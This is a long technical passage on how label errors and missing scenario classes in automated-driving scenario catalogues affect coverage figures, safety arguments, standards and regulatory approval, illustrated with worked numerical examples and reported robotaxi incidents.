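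*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a similar approach on a large scale to estimate how many of about five million Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person. Roughly one in 1,000 did. A simple word search first selected 6,840 reports, and a language-based classifier confirmed 5,333 of them. Because 78% of the selected reports were real cases, a few false positives could hardly distort the count. Human reviewers measured the classifier's error rates on a blind sample. The researchers also ran the classifier on 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the word search had missed. Their final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

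A driving team can do the same with looser detection rules. Suppose looser rules select 2,000 of the 100,000 segments, including 19 of the 20 events. A reviewer can check all 2,000 in about 11 hours, at 20 seconds per clip. Finding the last event is much harder. If reviewers check another 3,000 segments at random from the remaining 98,000 and find nothing, up to 98 missed events are still possible at 95% confidence.

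Estimating recall for a rare class therefore requires evidence from elsewhere. One option is to stage 50 cut-ins on a test track and count how many the software finds, although staged cut-ins may be easier to detect than real ones. Another is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If one method finds 16 real events, an independent method finds 15, and 12 are in both sets, the estimated total is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20. According to Rafe and Das, the two assumptions that most often fail are that the methods are independent and that all cases are equally easy to find. If there were four more cut-ins that neither method could detect, the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 24.

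Reviewers can estimate precision for a common class by checking a few hundred of its labels, far fewer than the software produces. They should also check any event that a test result depends on, such as the cut-in with the smallest gap, because a single measurement error can create it.

### False labels in coverage figures

Coverage is more sensitive to false labels than exposure is, because one false label can fill an empty cell. The invented database in the section on coverage had cut-ins with the tags "rain" and "lorry behind" but none with the tag "dark", so five of its six pairs of class and tag had at least one scenario. One false cut-in with the tag "dark" would raise coverage from 83% to 100%.

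Such an error becomes almost certain as the data grow. If the software processes 3,000 dark segments without a cut-in and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false cut-in is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Requiring ten scenarios per pair only delays the problem, since 20,000 such segments would produce about 20 false cut-ins. Measured coverage would rise as the team recorded more data, even if the data contained no real cut-in at night.

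False labels can also fill cells that real events leave empty in a table of gaps and speeds. On a bend, the software may mistake a car in the next lane for one that is cutting in. That car may be only 3 m ahead and travel at the same speed for a minute, which is rare in real cut-ins. The false cut-in therefore tends to appear in a cell of its own, and a team that counts filled cells would take it for a valuable rare case.

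Missed events have the opposite effect. They leave cells empty that should be full, so the team spends money recording more data than it needs but does not gain false confidence.

A team can avoid most of the problem by counting only confirmed scenarios. The highD experiment had ten classes and 18 tags, or 180 pairs. To show that each pair has ten scenarios, reviewers need to confirm at most 1,800 of the 237,497 that the software found, and fewer in practice because each scenario has several tags. They can begin with the pairs that have the fewest labels, where a false label does the most harm.

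### New classes that the labeller does not recognise

The sample sizes for finding missing classes assume that someone notices a new class when it appears in the recordings. For a class with a share of 0.0001, a team needs about 29,960 scenarios to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Suppose the software recognises only one in five of its scenarios as new and assigns the others to existing classes. The share that the team can notice falls to 0.00002, and the required number becomes

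ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00002) ≈ 149,800.

If the team stops at 29,960 scenarios, it has a 45% chance of having noticed the class. At 100 scenarios per hour, the difference is about 1,200 hours of driving. If the software assigns every scenario to an existing class, the team will not notice the class however long it drives.

The false classes that tracking errors create are easier to deal with, because they distort the Good–Turing and Chao estimates only through the classes seen once or twice, and reviewers can check every scenario in those classes. The earlier example had 15 classes seen once and 22 seen twice, so reviewers would need to check only 15 + 44 = 59 scenarios.

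New classes are harder to find when their scenarios carry the label of an existing class. Reviewers can search the scenarios that only just satisfy a class's rules, and a random sample from each large class. To estimate how often the software recognises something new, a team can delete a known class from the catalogue and run the software again. If the team deletes "cut-in" and the software labels 400 of 500 confirmed cut-ins as "following", it recognises one in five as new. A truly unknown class may be easier or harder to recognise than a cut-in, so the team should repeat the test with several classes and base its sample size on the worst result.

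## Using the catalogue as evidence in a safety argument

A developer still has to connect its coverage figures and label error rates to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough. It does this in a safety argument, which supports broad claims with narrower ones and the narrowest claims with evidence. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram because readers can easily overlook a missing step in a long text.

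### An argument as a diagram

Researchers at the University of York devised *goal structuring notation* (GSN) for such diagrams in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the rules, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines a symbol for each part of an argument. The table applies these symbols to the cut-in, with invented figures.

| Element | Symbol | Example |
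|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | G1: The vehicle handles motorway cut-ins safely enough |
| Context | Rounded box | C1: Motorways up to 130 km/h, without snow |
| Strategy (how narrower claims support a broader one) | Parallelogram | S1: Argue from how often cut-ins happen, which ones the tests include and how the vehicle responds |
| Supporting goals | Rectangles | G2: Cut-ins happen at most 0.6 times per hour |
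| | | G3: The tests include the gaps and speeds found on these roads |
| | | G4: At most one cut-in in 100,000 leads to a crash |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A1: The cut-in labels are correct |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circles | Recordings for G2 and G3, a simulation report for G4 |

Arrows with solid heads run from G1 through the strategy to G2, G3 and G4, and from each of these to its evidence. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context and the assumption. The diagram represents the claim that if G2, G3 and G4 are true, G1 is true. It must not contain loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

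SCSC stresses that drawing an argument this way does not make it true, but it does let a reader find the weak point and question it. The weak point here is A1, because it is an assumption, which the notation defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". All three supporting goals depend on the labels, since the recordings supply the exposure, the range of gaps and the mix of tests used to calculate the crash rate. The diagram includes no evidence that the labels are right.

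### The completeness argument

Glasmacher and colleagues use GSN to argue for a claim about the catalogue itself, that a scenario concept is complete. They divide the claim by the six layers, reasoning that every element of a scenario belongs to one of them. They also divide each journey by the pieces of road it crosses, such as a junction, a roundabout or a stretch between junctions. Each part of the journey lasts from when the ego vehicle enters a piece of road until it leaves. They argue that this division loses nothing that matters, because the pieces together cover all the road space.

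The published example deals with layer 4, the moving objects. The concept captures moving objects if it has all the base scenarios and necessary combinations of them. The base scenarios in turn depend on the list of abstract traffic properties and the ontology that combines them.

At each step, Glasmacher and colleagues test a *counter-hypothesis*, a statement that would break the argument if it were true. For the base scenarios, the counter-hypothesis is that their definitions are incomplete. A branch of the ontology with no corresponding scenario class would confirm this, as would a stretch of recorded traffic that fits no class. The step holds if the evidence refutes the counter-hypothesis. If the evidence confirms it, either the concept is incomplete or the reasoning behind the step is inadequate.

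The evidence can come from knowledge, such as expert surveys or the known limits of a sensor. It can also come from data, such as a search for unclassified situations, a saturation curve or simulations that show which parameters affect the outcome. Both kinds are necessary. A person can identify the wrong-way driver by considering the possible directions of travel, even if none has been recorded, but data are needed to find situations that nobody foresaw.

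Glasmacher and colleagues also collect concerns from regulators, simulation engineers, customers and the public, and break them down in the same way. This lets people who did not design the concept raise objections to it.

### What the inD test can establish

In the inD test described in the first section, every second of the 13,499 trajectories from four junctions fell into at least one base scenario, which refuted the counter-hypothesis for this data set.

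The researchers then checked the abstract properties by rebuilding the recorded movements from each scenario's parameters. The rebuilt paths differed slightly from the real ones. Whether the difference matters depends on the vehicle under test, so finding out would require simulations with a specific system. As the data grew, the number of scenario types and the range of starting speeds both levelled off. Glasmacher and colleagues do not say whether they levelled off enough, because that depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much confidence the wider safety argument needs.

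If the 13,499 trajectories without an unclassified moment were independent, the calculation used for missing classes would put the share of trajectories with such a moment below about 0.02%, at 95% confidence. This limit is too optimistic, because cars at the same junction react to the same lights and to each other. It also assumes that nobody adjusted the classes or rules after looking at these recordings, and it applies only to the four junctions recorded.

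The test also detects a labelling error only if the software fails to recognise a scenario and leaves a gap, which counts against completeness. A second of driving given the wrong class still counts as covered, so swapping the names of two classes in the software would not change the result. The ban on negative definitions helps prevent wrong labels, but a positive definition can still be too loose, as when the motorcycle riding between lanes is labelled as an ordinary cut-in.

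Glasmacher and colleagues also leave out perception by assuming that only the paths of other road users matter to the system. The transporter carrying a backward-facing car follows the same path as any other lorry, so under this assumption it is ordinary traffic. The assumption is reasonable for testing the software that plans the vehicle's movements, but the argument for a whole vehicle with cameras would need further branches for whatever can cause perception errors.

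### Replacing the assumption about labels

To close the gap in the first diagram, a team can turn assumption A1 into a goal that needs evidence: "The labels are accurate enough for this use." Evidence is needed because poor labels can teach a neural network systematic errors and make its test results misleadingly good or bad. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists insufficient labelling quality among 14 safety concerns for networks that interpret sensor data. The goal is worded "accurate enough" rather than "correct" because Abrecht and colleagues consider perfect labelling out of reach.

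Whether the labels are accurate enough depends on how they will be used. An engineer who draws 50 cut-ins for testing can check each one by hand, so false labels do little harm, but the same false labels can badly distort an exposure estimate for a rare class. The team should therefore state the use and the permitted error before it audits the labels, because otherwise it can declare any result good enough.

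Five supporting goals would cover the ground.

| Supporting goal | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions are unambiguous | Two programmers implement the written rules separately and get the same labels | A threshold is missing from the rules, such as the time gap within which a car counts as the leader |
| The labellers are competent | Training records and blind relabelling for people; tests on comparable recordings for software | The team installed a new tracker after the test |
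| The team has measured the errors in each class | Precision and recall with their uncertainty, by road, weather and vehicle | Reviewers checked only the events that the software had found |
| The team has dealt with the border cases | Tie-break rules, a count of discarded clips, tests on both sides of each boundary | The discarded clips contain the smallest gaps |
| The risk figure includes the remaining error | A calculation that allows for missed and false events | It gives missed cut-ins the same crash risk as the others without evidence |

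These goals depend on each other. If the definition of a cut-in is ambiguous, nobody can tell how many labels are wrong, and the audit in the third row mostly measures how the reviewers interpret the rules. A team should therefore settle the definitions before paying for an audit.

For the first row, Hawkins recommends that experienced people from different backgrounds review the scenario descriptions, and suggests showing them simulations so that everyone pictures the same event. Reviewers watching a simulation would quickly notice if they disagreed about whether a car that stays in the lane for 1.5 seconds has cut in. Hawkins also recommends checking the scenarios against data from vehicles in operation.

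No team will remove every doubt about its labels, and GSN has an extension for arguing that a remaining doubt is acceptable. SCSC illustrates it with an insulin pump. A fault in the word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. In the example, this doubt is acceptable because nobody has reported such faults and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document.

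The second reason does not carry over well to scenario labels. If the software misses the closest cut-ins, engineers draw no tests from them, so the vehicle passes and the results do not reveal the error. A team that wants to argue this way needs a check that does not depend on the labels, such as the fixed tests at a gap of 5 m mentioned earlier.

### Label faults in a numerical safety target

The requirement in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier safety arguments for machine learning and finds that they either assumed the data was good or only documented its faults. It proposes including the share of wrong labels in the calculation.

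In one example, a neural network looks for stop signs in camera images. The developer has to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of the network missing a sign without giving a warning is at most 0.2%. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, a network exactly at this limit would miss 200 signs without warning on average. A network over the limit could miss fewer than 200 by luck, so the developer has to find fewer than 149 such misses.

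Now suppose that 0.1% of the labels are wrong, or 100 in 100,000. The developer could ignore these mistakes if they were independent of the network's failures, because the network would then fail on only about 0.2% of the 100 mislabelled images, or 0.2 images on average. But images that are hard to label tend to be hard for the network too. An annotator and the network may both overlook a stop sign behind a branch, and the test then counts the network's answer as correct because it matches the label.

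Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a failure. This gives

true failure probability ≤ measured failure probability + probability of a wrong label.

The wrong labels take up half of the 0.2%, which leaves 0.1% for failures the test can detect. The number of missed signs the developer finds must now be below 64 instead of below 149.

They then add other influences on the result. A vehicle may leave the domain the network was tested for, for instance by crossing a border, and they count every such use as a failure. But the system may also notice some of its own failures and slow down or hand over control. The table shows the highest failure probability that the test may establish in each case.

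| What the calculation includes | Perfect labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of uses outside the domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a monitor that detects at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a GPS check that detects about half of the uses outside the domain | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The third row may be too favourable. The 30% comes from a sample of 200 failures, of which the monitor detected 85, with a deduction for chance. If the developer uses the labels to identify failures, the sample leaves out any that wrong labels hide. The annotator, the network and the monitor may all miss a sign behind a branch. If the monitor detected none of the hidden failures, the permitted figure would fall from 0.11% to about 0.07%.

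Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong labels from how often annotators agree. That estimate can be too low, because two annotators who both overlook a sign still agree.

The formula also shows when labels are too poor to support a target. If more than about 0.19% of the labels are wrong, the network could find every labelled sign in the 100,000 images and still not meet the 0.2% limit. In the large audit of driving events described earlier, even the best class had 0.4% wrong labels. A target this strict needs either far more accurate test labels or a less pessimistic assumption about the failures that wrong labels hide.

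For cut-ins, the worst-case assumption is too pessimistic to be useful. Take the earlier example again, with all figures invented: there are 0.5 real cut-ins per hour, and the software finds 80% of them. In a million hours, it misses 100,000 of the 500,000 cut-ins. Suppose simulations show one crash per 100,000 of the cut-ins it finds. Suppose also that the missed ones are closer on average, because many of the cars come out of the blind spot, and that they lead to a crash ten times as often.

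| Assumption about the missed cut-ins | Expected crashes per million hours |
|---|---|
| They do not exist | 4 |
| They are as risky as the others | 5 |
| They are ten times as risky | 14 |
| Every one leads to a crash | 100,004 |

Correcting the count for recall raises the estimate only from 4 to 5, while the true figure is 14, because the correction restores the right number of cut-ins but assigns them the wrong risk. Assuming the worst case doesn't help either, since no vehicle could pass under it. The team needs to find out what the missed cut-ins are like, for example by recording a sample of them with side cameras and running it in simulation. They can then replace the guess in the third row with the result, adding a margin for the size of the sample.

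### What standards require of the data

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine-learning work usually starts with existing data, while safety engineers first specify what the data must be like. The standards for self-driving vehicles take the safety engineers' approach, in varying detail.

ISO 21448 addresses data mainly through hazards. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the chosen test methods must provide "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", and after release the manufacturer must monitor whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Torc's *Introducing The ML FMEA* notes that the standard also requires developers to look for weaknesses in the measurement data for machine learning, and that an annex describes an analysis of the training process. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning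 Certification* (2020) quotes a passage from the standard's 2019 forerunner that called for attention to "unintended bias or distortion in the collected data".

ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, goes further by requiring developers to define a lifecycle for their data sets, analyse how faults in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each data requirement back to the safety requirement it comes from. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) bases a framework on these guidelines and treats annotation as a stage of the lifecycle, alongside collection, curation and maintenance.

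Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a network that recognises traffic signs. The developer sets requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of about 52,000 images. One accuracy requirement is that the box around a sign contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The evidence for meeting this requirement is that annotators receive training on partly hidden signs and reviewers check a random sample of the boxes.

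The rule is clear and the check is sensible, but Hawkins gives no permitted error rate or sample size. The safety requirements in the same example are numerical. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, so it may fail in 5%. By the formula of Kläs and colleagues, having 1% of labels wrong would use up a fifth of that 5%, so a team could derive the permitted label error from the detection requirement.

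UL 4600 is a standard for the safety arguments of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its scope (UL, 2023) covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including test data, field reports and other validation data as well as training data. It therefore fits a scenario catalogue better than rules for training data do, because a team may use its labelled cut-ins only to choose tests. The scope also covers defects in data processing and in engineering tools, which plausibly include labelling software. It excludes the question of how much risk society should accept.

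Developers have published parts of their own methods. According to Glasmacher and colleagues' summary, Waymo's safety case connects claims to evidence through arguments and grades the evidence by how much confidence it provides. A label audit would fit into such a scheme, and a blind check of every class would earn a higher grade than a spot check by the annotators' own supervisor. Torc, which develops self-driving lorries, applies failure mode and effects analysis to machine learning. In this long-established method, engineers list how each step of a process can fail and what would follow.

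None of these requirements specifies how many labels may be wrong. That is probably unavoidable, since a 1% error rate may be harmless for a common class but disastrous for a rare one. But it leaves the developer to set the limit that an assessor will use to judge its labels.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

A safety argument starts from its conclusion, and the people who write it usually want to release the vehicle. Critics object that this invites confirmation bias, because the writers look for evidence to support each claim and stop once every claim has some. A catalogue gives a team many ways to do this, such as choosing a coverage metric that the database already satisfies or testing completeness on the recordings used to derive the scenario classes.

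Even in careful research such as the inD example, the parties can be closely linked. Eckstein co-authored the completeness argument, the scenario concept it examines and the data set used to test it. This does not make the result wrong, but recordings from another group and another country would have been more likely to reveal a situation that no class covers.

Writing counter-hypotheses is one way to answer the objection, because the team must say in advance what would prove it wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends a similar approach and added symbols for it in the 2021 version of Goal Structuring Notation. Anyone can attach a challenge to a claim, to a piece of evidence or to the link between them. A *rebuttal* is a counter-claim with its own supporting argument, while an *undercutting* challenge points directly to contrary evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*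 (2021) gives generic challenges of this kind that reviewers can adapt.

Suppose a team claims that its software rarely misses a cut-in, and cites the road test in which tag rules found 33 of 36 cut-ins. A reviewer can undercut the claim by pointing out that two of the three missed cars came out of the blind spot. The team can answer with new evidence, such as a test with side cameras. If it can't, the diagram shows the claim as defeated, and the team has to decide which other claims fail too. In the first diagram, both the exposure in G2 and the range of gaps in G3 would be in doubt.

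SCSC leaves it to experts to judge how far a defeat spreads, which gives the people writing a safety argument some room to protect their conclusion. In one of its examples, the experts reject the reasoning that connects a claim to its support but still regard the claim as true, although they then have to find new support for it. A finished argument may also contain unanswered challenges if the people writing it accept them as remaining doubts.

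Independent review limits that freedom. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. An assessor doing such an audit would notice if the cut-in labels had no evidence behind them, but would have to go back to the recordings to discover that the evidence misses the closest cut-ins.

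## Getting approval and updating the catalogue after deployment

A developer with a finished safety argument still needs approval to sell its vehicles or, in the United States, has to certify them itself. Regulators mostly ask the developer to choose and defend its own scenarios, rather than writing a fixed catalogue and setting a required level of completeness. They then rely on reports from the road to learn what everyone missed.

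### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Its members voted twice on identical requirements because two treaties govern vehicle rules (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer with approval in one member country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. UN officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

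The manufacturer supplies the scenarios. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it must also present a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an approval authority or designated assessor reviews the case. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

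The forum has considered a catalogue of its own. In 2019, the United Kingdom proposed that the UN store one for certifying vehicles in simulated and physical tests. By 2023, delegates were asking who would maintain it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Multi-User Scenario Catalogue for CAVs (MUSICC)* (2019). In September 2026, the forum's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force to exchange information about scenarios. Under the proposed terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, the task force would not be allowed to propose a regulatory catalogue or database.

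A common catalogue would let an assessor see at once which classes a manufacturer had left out. But manufacturers could tune their systems to the list, and someone would have to keep it current. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, considered it infeasible even to define track tests for every combination of system and ODD, partly because the tests would need continuous updating.

Assessors can run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed explanation of how to choose them, based on the system, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor who starts from the manufacturer's scenarios may not notice that a situation is missing, such as a wrong-way driver. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that SAE, an engineering association, proposed letting the authority name missing situations and request more test evidence.

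The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, complained that the draft gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Without one, each manufacturer has to propose its own limits for missing classes and wrong labels, and the assessor has to judge them. Assessors may reach different decisions, yet a vehicle approved by one can enter every country in the 1958 treaty. A guidance document sent to the forum in November 2026 is meant to make assessors' decisions more consistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

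### What a precise rule looks like

An older UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, is much more specific about cut-ins. If a slower car moves into the lane, the system has to avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

The time to collision, in seconds, is the gap divided by the speed difference v, in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay and assumes braking at 6 m/s². Timing starts when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

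For a car that is 5 m/s slower, the limit is 5/12 + 0.35 ≈ 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. The system must therefore handle the cut-in at 5 m from the section on border cases, but it need not handle one at 3 m. At 12 m, it must handle speed differences up to about 10 m/s. The rule also settles the border case of a car whose wheel gets only 20 cm past the marking, which does not count as a cut-in.

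Such precision is possible because everyone already knows about cut-ins. The formula gives no help with a situation that nobody has listed.

### The European Union, China and the United States

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles combines the two approaches. An annex lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios, including lane changes, crossings and cut-ins, and the manufacturer has to add any others its ODD requires. The manufacturer also has to report safety-critical events after release.

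The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, adds a list for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer selects the tests that fit its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require more scenarios.

In one test, the car must stop for an object in its path in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a system cannot detect a small child lying on the ground, its maker could specify something larger, and the listed test would not expose the weakness. The system must still avoid collisions with all road users in its path, but an authority would have to request another test to find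 the problem.

Neither list has a required figure for completeness or label errors. The Commission calls the parking scenarios "basic test cases", so passing them is no evidence that the list covers everything.

China has also approved its first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under some conditions, effective from 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that systems must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. The article covers driver monitoring and emergency stops but mentions no scenario list, completeness threshold or reporting duty. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. The rules therefore probably require a safety case and in-service reports, and the added provisions may include fixed tests.

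American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal standard yet prescribes scenarios for self-driving systems. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and wants to finish before the current presidential term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That certainty requires a fixed list of tests, so the American rules may be closer to a regulatory catalogue than the UN rules are.

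NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and validation. Companies must already report certain crashes, and NHTSA has asked to renew this requirement in a reduced form. The United States voted for the UN rules under the 1998 treaty. That vote commits it to start a national process, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can still decline to adopt the rules if it gives its reasons.

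### From scenarios to test cases

Two ISO standards help manufacturers choose and justify their scenarios. ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes a framework for evaluating automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It groups dangers by the part of the driving task they disturb. When another car cuts in, for example, spray can disturb perception, that car's movement disturbs the plan, and a wet road disturbs braking.

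The framework focuses on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A cut-in at 12 m with a speed difference of 5 m/s is foreseeable because it happens in ordinary traffic, and preventable because a competent and careful driver would avoid a crash. With a 2 m gap and a 10 m/s difference, a crash may be unavoidable for any driver.

Label errors can move the first of these boundaries, because software that misses the closest cut-ins makes small gaps look unforeseeable.

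ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. A scenario describes what happens on the road, while a test case also specifies the purpose, the starting conditions, where to run the test and the expected result. For the cut-in, the test case might specify a proving ground, an ego speed of 25 m/s, a gap of 12 m and an expected result of no contact. Engineers can prioritise common, dangerous or informative scenarios, but only from those they already have.

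### Connecting databases with different labels

Each manufacturer's recordings cover only part of the traffic, so European projects are trying to connect scenario databases. SUNRISE, an EU-funded project that ended in 2025, designed a framework that lets users search several databases and receive scenarios in common formats. SYNERGIES, which began in 2024, is developing a shared European platform.

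Databases with a common format can read each other's files, but their labels may still not be comparable. Suppose two databases each cover 1,000 hours of similar motorway driving with 500 cut-ins. In 50 of these, the other car leaves the lane within two seconds. Database A uses the tag rules from the earlier sections and stores all 500. Database B requires the car to stay in the lane for two seconds, so it stores only 450.

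A search for "cut-in" returns 950 scenarios from 2,000 hours, an exposure of 0.475 per hour. That figure is wrong under both definitions, which give 0.5 and 0.45. The short stays also make up a smaller share of the combined data than of real traffic.

The user can apply the two-second rule to A's scenarios and delete 50. Adding the 50 that B never stored requires B's original recordings, which B's owner may not be willing or allowed to share. Merged databases therefore tend to use the narrowest definition, which leaves out some of the hardest cases.

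An empty search result is also ambiguous. Database B may contain no wrong-way drivers because none appeared in the recordings, or because its software did not search for them. Each database should therefore list the classes its software searched for, the hours of driving searched and the recall. It should also identify the source recordings, since two databases may both contain scenarios from a public data set such as highD, and a user who added their totals together would count the same cut-ins twice.

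### Three failures on the road

When a released vehicle fails, the catalogue may have lacked the relevant class of scenario, the developer may have run too few tests of a known class, or the developer may have known that the system could fail. Three American cases show how hard it is for outsiders to tell which of these was the cause.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the robotaxi's system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

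Cruise had clearly considered what its vehicle should do after a collision, since it had programmed the vehicle to pull over. It may not have prepared adequately for a collision that leaves a person under the vehicle. The public record does not show whether Cruise's catalogue lacked this case or its tests covered it poorly.

In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the calculation for missing classes, a fleet would have to drive 30 to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one such event. Ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed this scenario, though an engineer could have imagined it by asking what might be under the car after a crash.

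The second case concerns school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children get on or off. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for them. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by late 2025. Five of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem, so at least those five involved a class of scenario that Waymo already knew about.

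The record does not show how thoroughly Waymo had tested the "stopped school bus" class before the first incidents. A catalogue can include this class but have tests only for a car approaching from behind on a straight road. Coverage of the class would look complete unless approach angle was one of its parameters. In a case in Atlanta, Waymo said its car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible.

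Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway operations in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Construction zones belong to layer 3 of the six-layer model, and the company very likely had a scenario class for them. It is more plausible that Waymo tested particular layouts too little, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a failure in layouts it had tested.

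To settle such questions, an investigator would need the catalogue as it stood at release, the tests run for the relevant class and their results. Developers rarely publish these. The UN task force could help, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information* proposes sharing knowledge from incident investigations to support scenario development. Three well-known failures cannot show how common missing classes are, but they suggest that having a class in the catalogue is a weak guarantee of safety.

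### Updating the catalogue

An update starts with a surprising recording. Vehicles can save recordings of hard braking, near misses, requests for remote help and driving that fits no class. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the European Commission has tested warning signs of this kind on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

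Such signals can select clips for review, but they depend on what the vehicle perceives, so another car that stays in its blind spot may not trigger any of them. A team should also save a random sample of apparently ordinary driving and check it with independent sensors where possible.

Suppose a released vehicle brakes late for a motorcycle that rides between two lanes and moves into the gap ahead. The software has labelled this as an ordinary cut-in. Reviewers first check whether the tracks and the label are right under the existing rules. If they are, the team has three options:

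- **Keep the definition** if engineers can reproduce the event with the existing parameters, and extend their ranges if necessary.
- **Widen the definition** if the event needs a new parameter, such as a starting position between lanes, but otherwise calls for the same tests.
- **Create a new class** if it needs different tests or its statistics differ clearly from those of other cut-ins.

A new class is reasonable here, because a motorcycle between lanes is narrower, often arrives from behind and may be hidden until late. The team then runs the new rules on its old recordings. In this invented example, it recorded 1,000 hours in each year:

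| Year | Cut-ins, old definition | Cut-ins, new definition | Motorcycles from between lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400 | 370 | 30 |
| 2026 | 420 | 380 | 40 |

If the team compared its 2025 count under the original definition with its 2026 count under the new one, cut-ins would seem to have fallen from 400 to 380, although they rose under either definition. Counts are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

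If the 2025 recordings no longer exist, the team can apply both rules to the 2026 data and scale the old count by the ratio of the two results. This gives 400 × 380 / 420 ≈ 362, which is lower than the true 370 because motorcycles made up a smaller share of cut-ins in 2025. Without the recordings, the team also cannot search for motorcycles that the old software labelled as "following".

The team then recalculates its other figures, some of which will get worse. For example, the highD experiment had ten classes. Adding an eleventh, with a single scenario that has four of the 18 tags, would reduce tag-based coverage from 100% to 184/198, or 93%, even though the catalogue has improved. A regulator that rewarded high coverage would discourage manufacturers from adding classes.

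Finding a new class also raises the limit on the combined share of missing classes. In the earlier example, all 29,956 new scenarios fitted the catalogue and the limit was 0.0001. If one of them had belonged to a new class, the limit for the original catalogue would have been about 4.74 / 29,956 ≈ 0.00016. The team would then need about 17,500 more scenarios, all fitting the original catalogue, to bring the limit back to 0.0001.

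Finally, the team amends the safety argument. The motorcycle confirms a counter-hypothesis, so any claim that assumed the set of classes was complete is in doubt until new tests support it. The developer may also have to narrow the ODD in the meantime, as Waymo did when it stopped using freeways.

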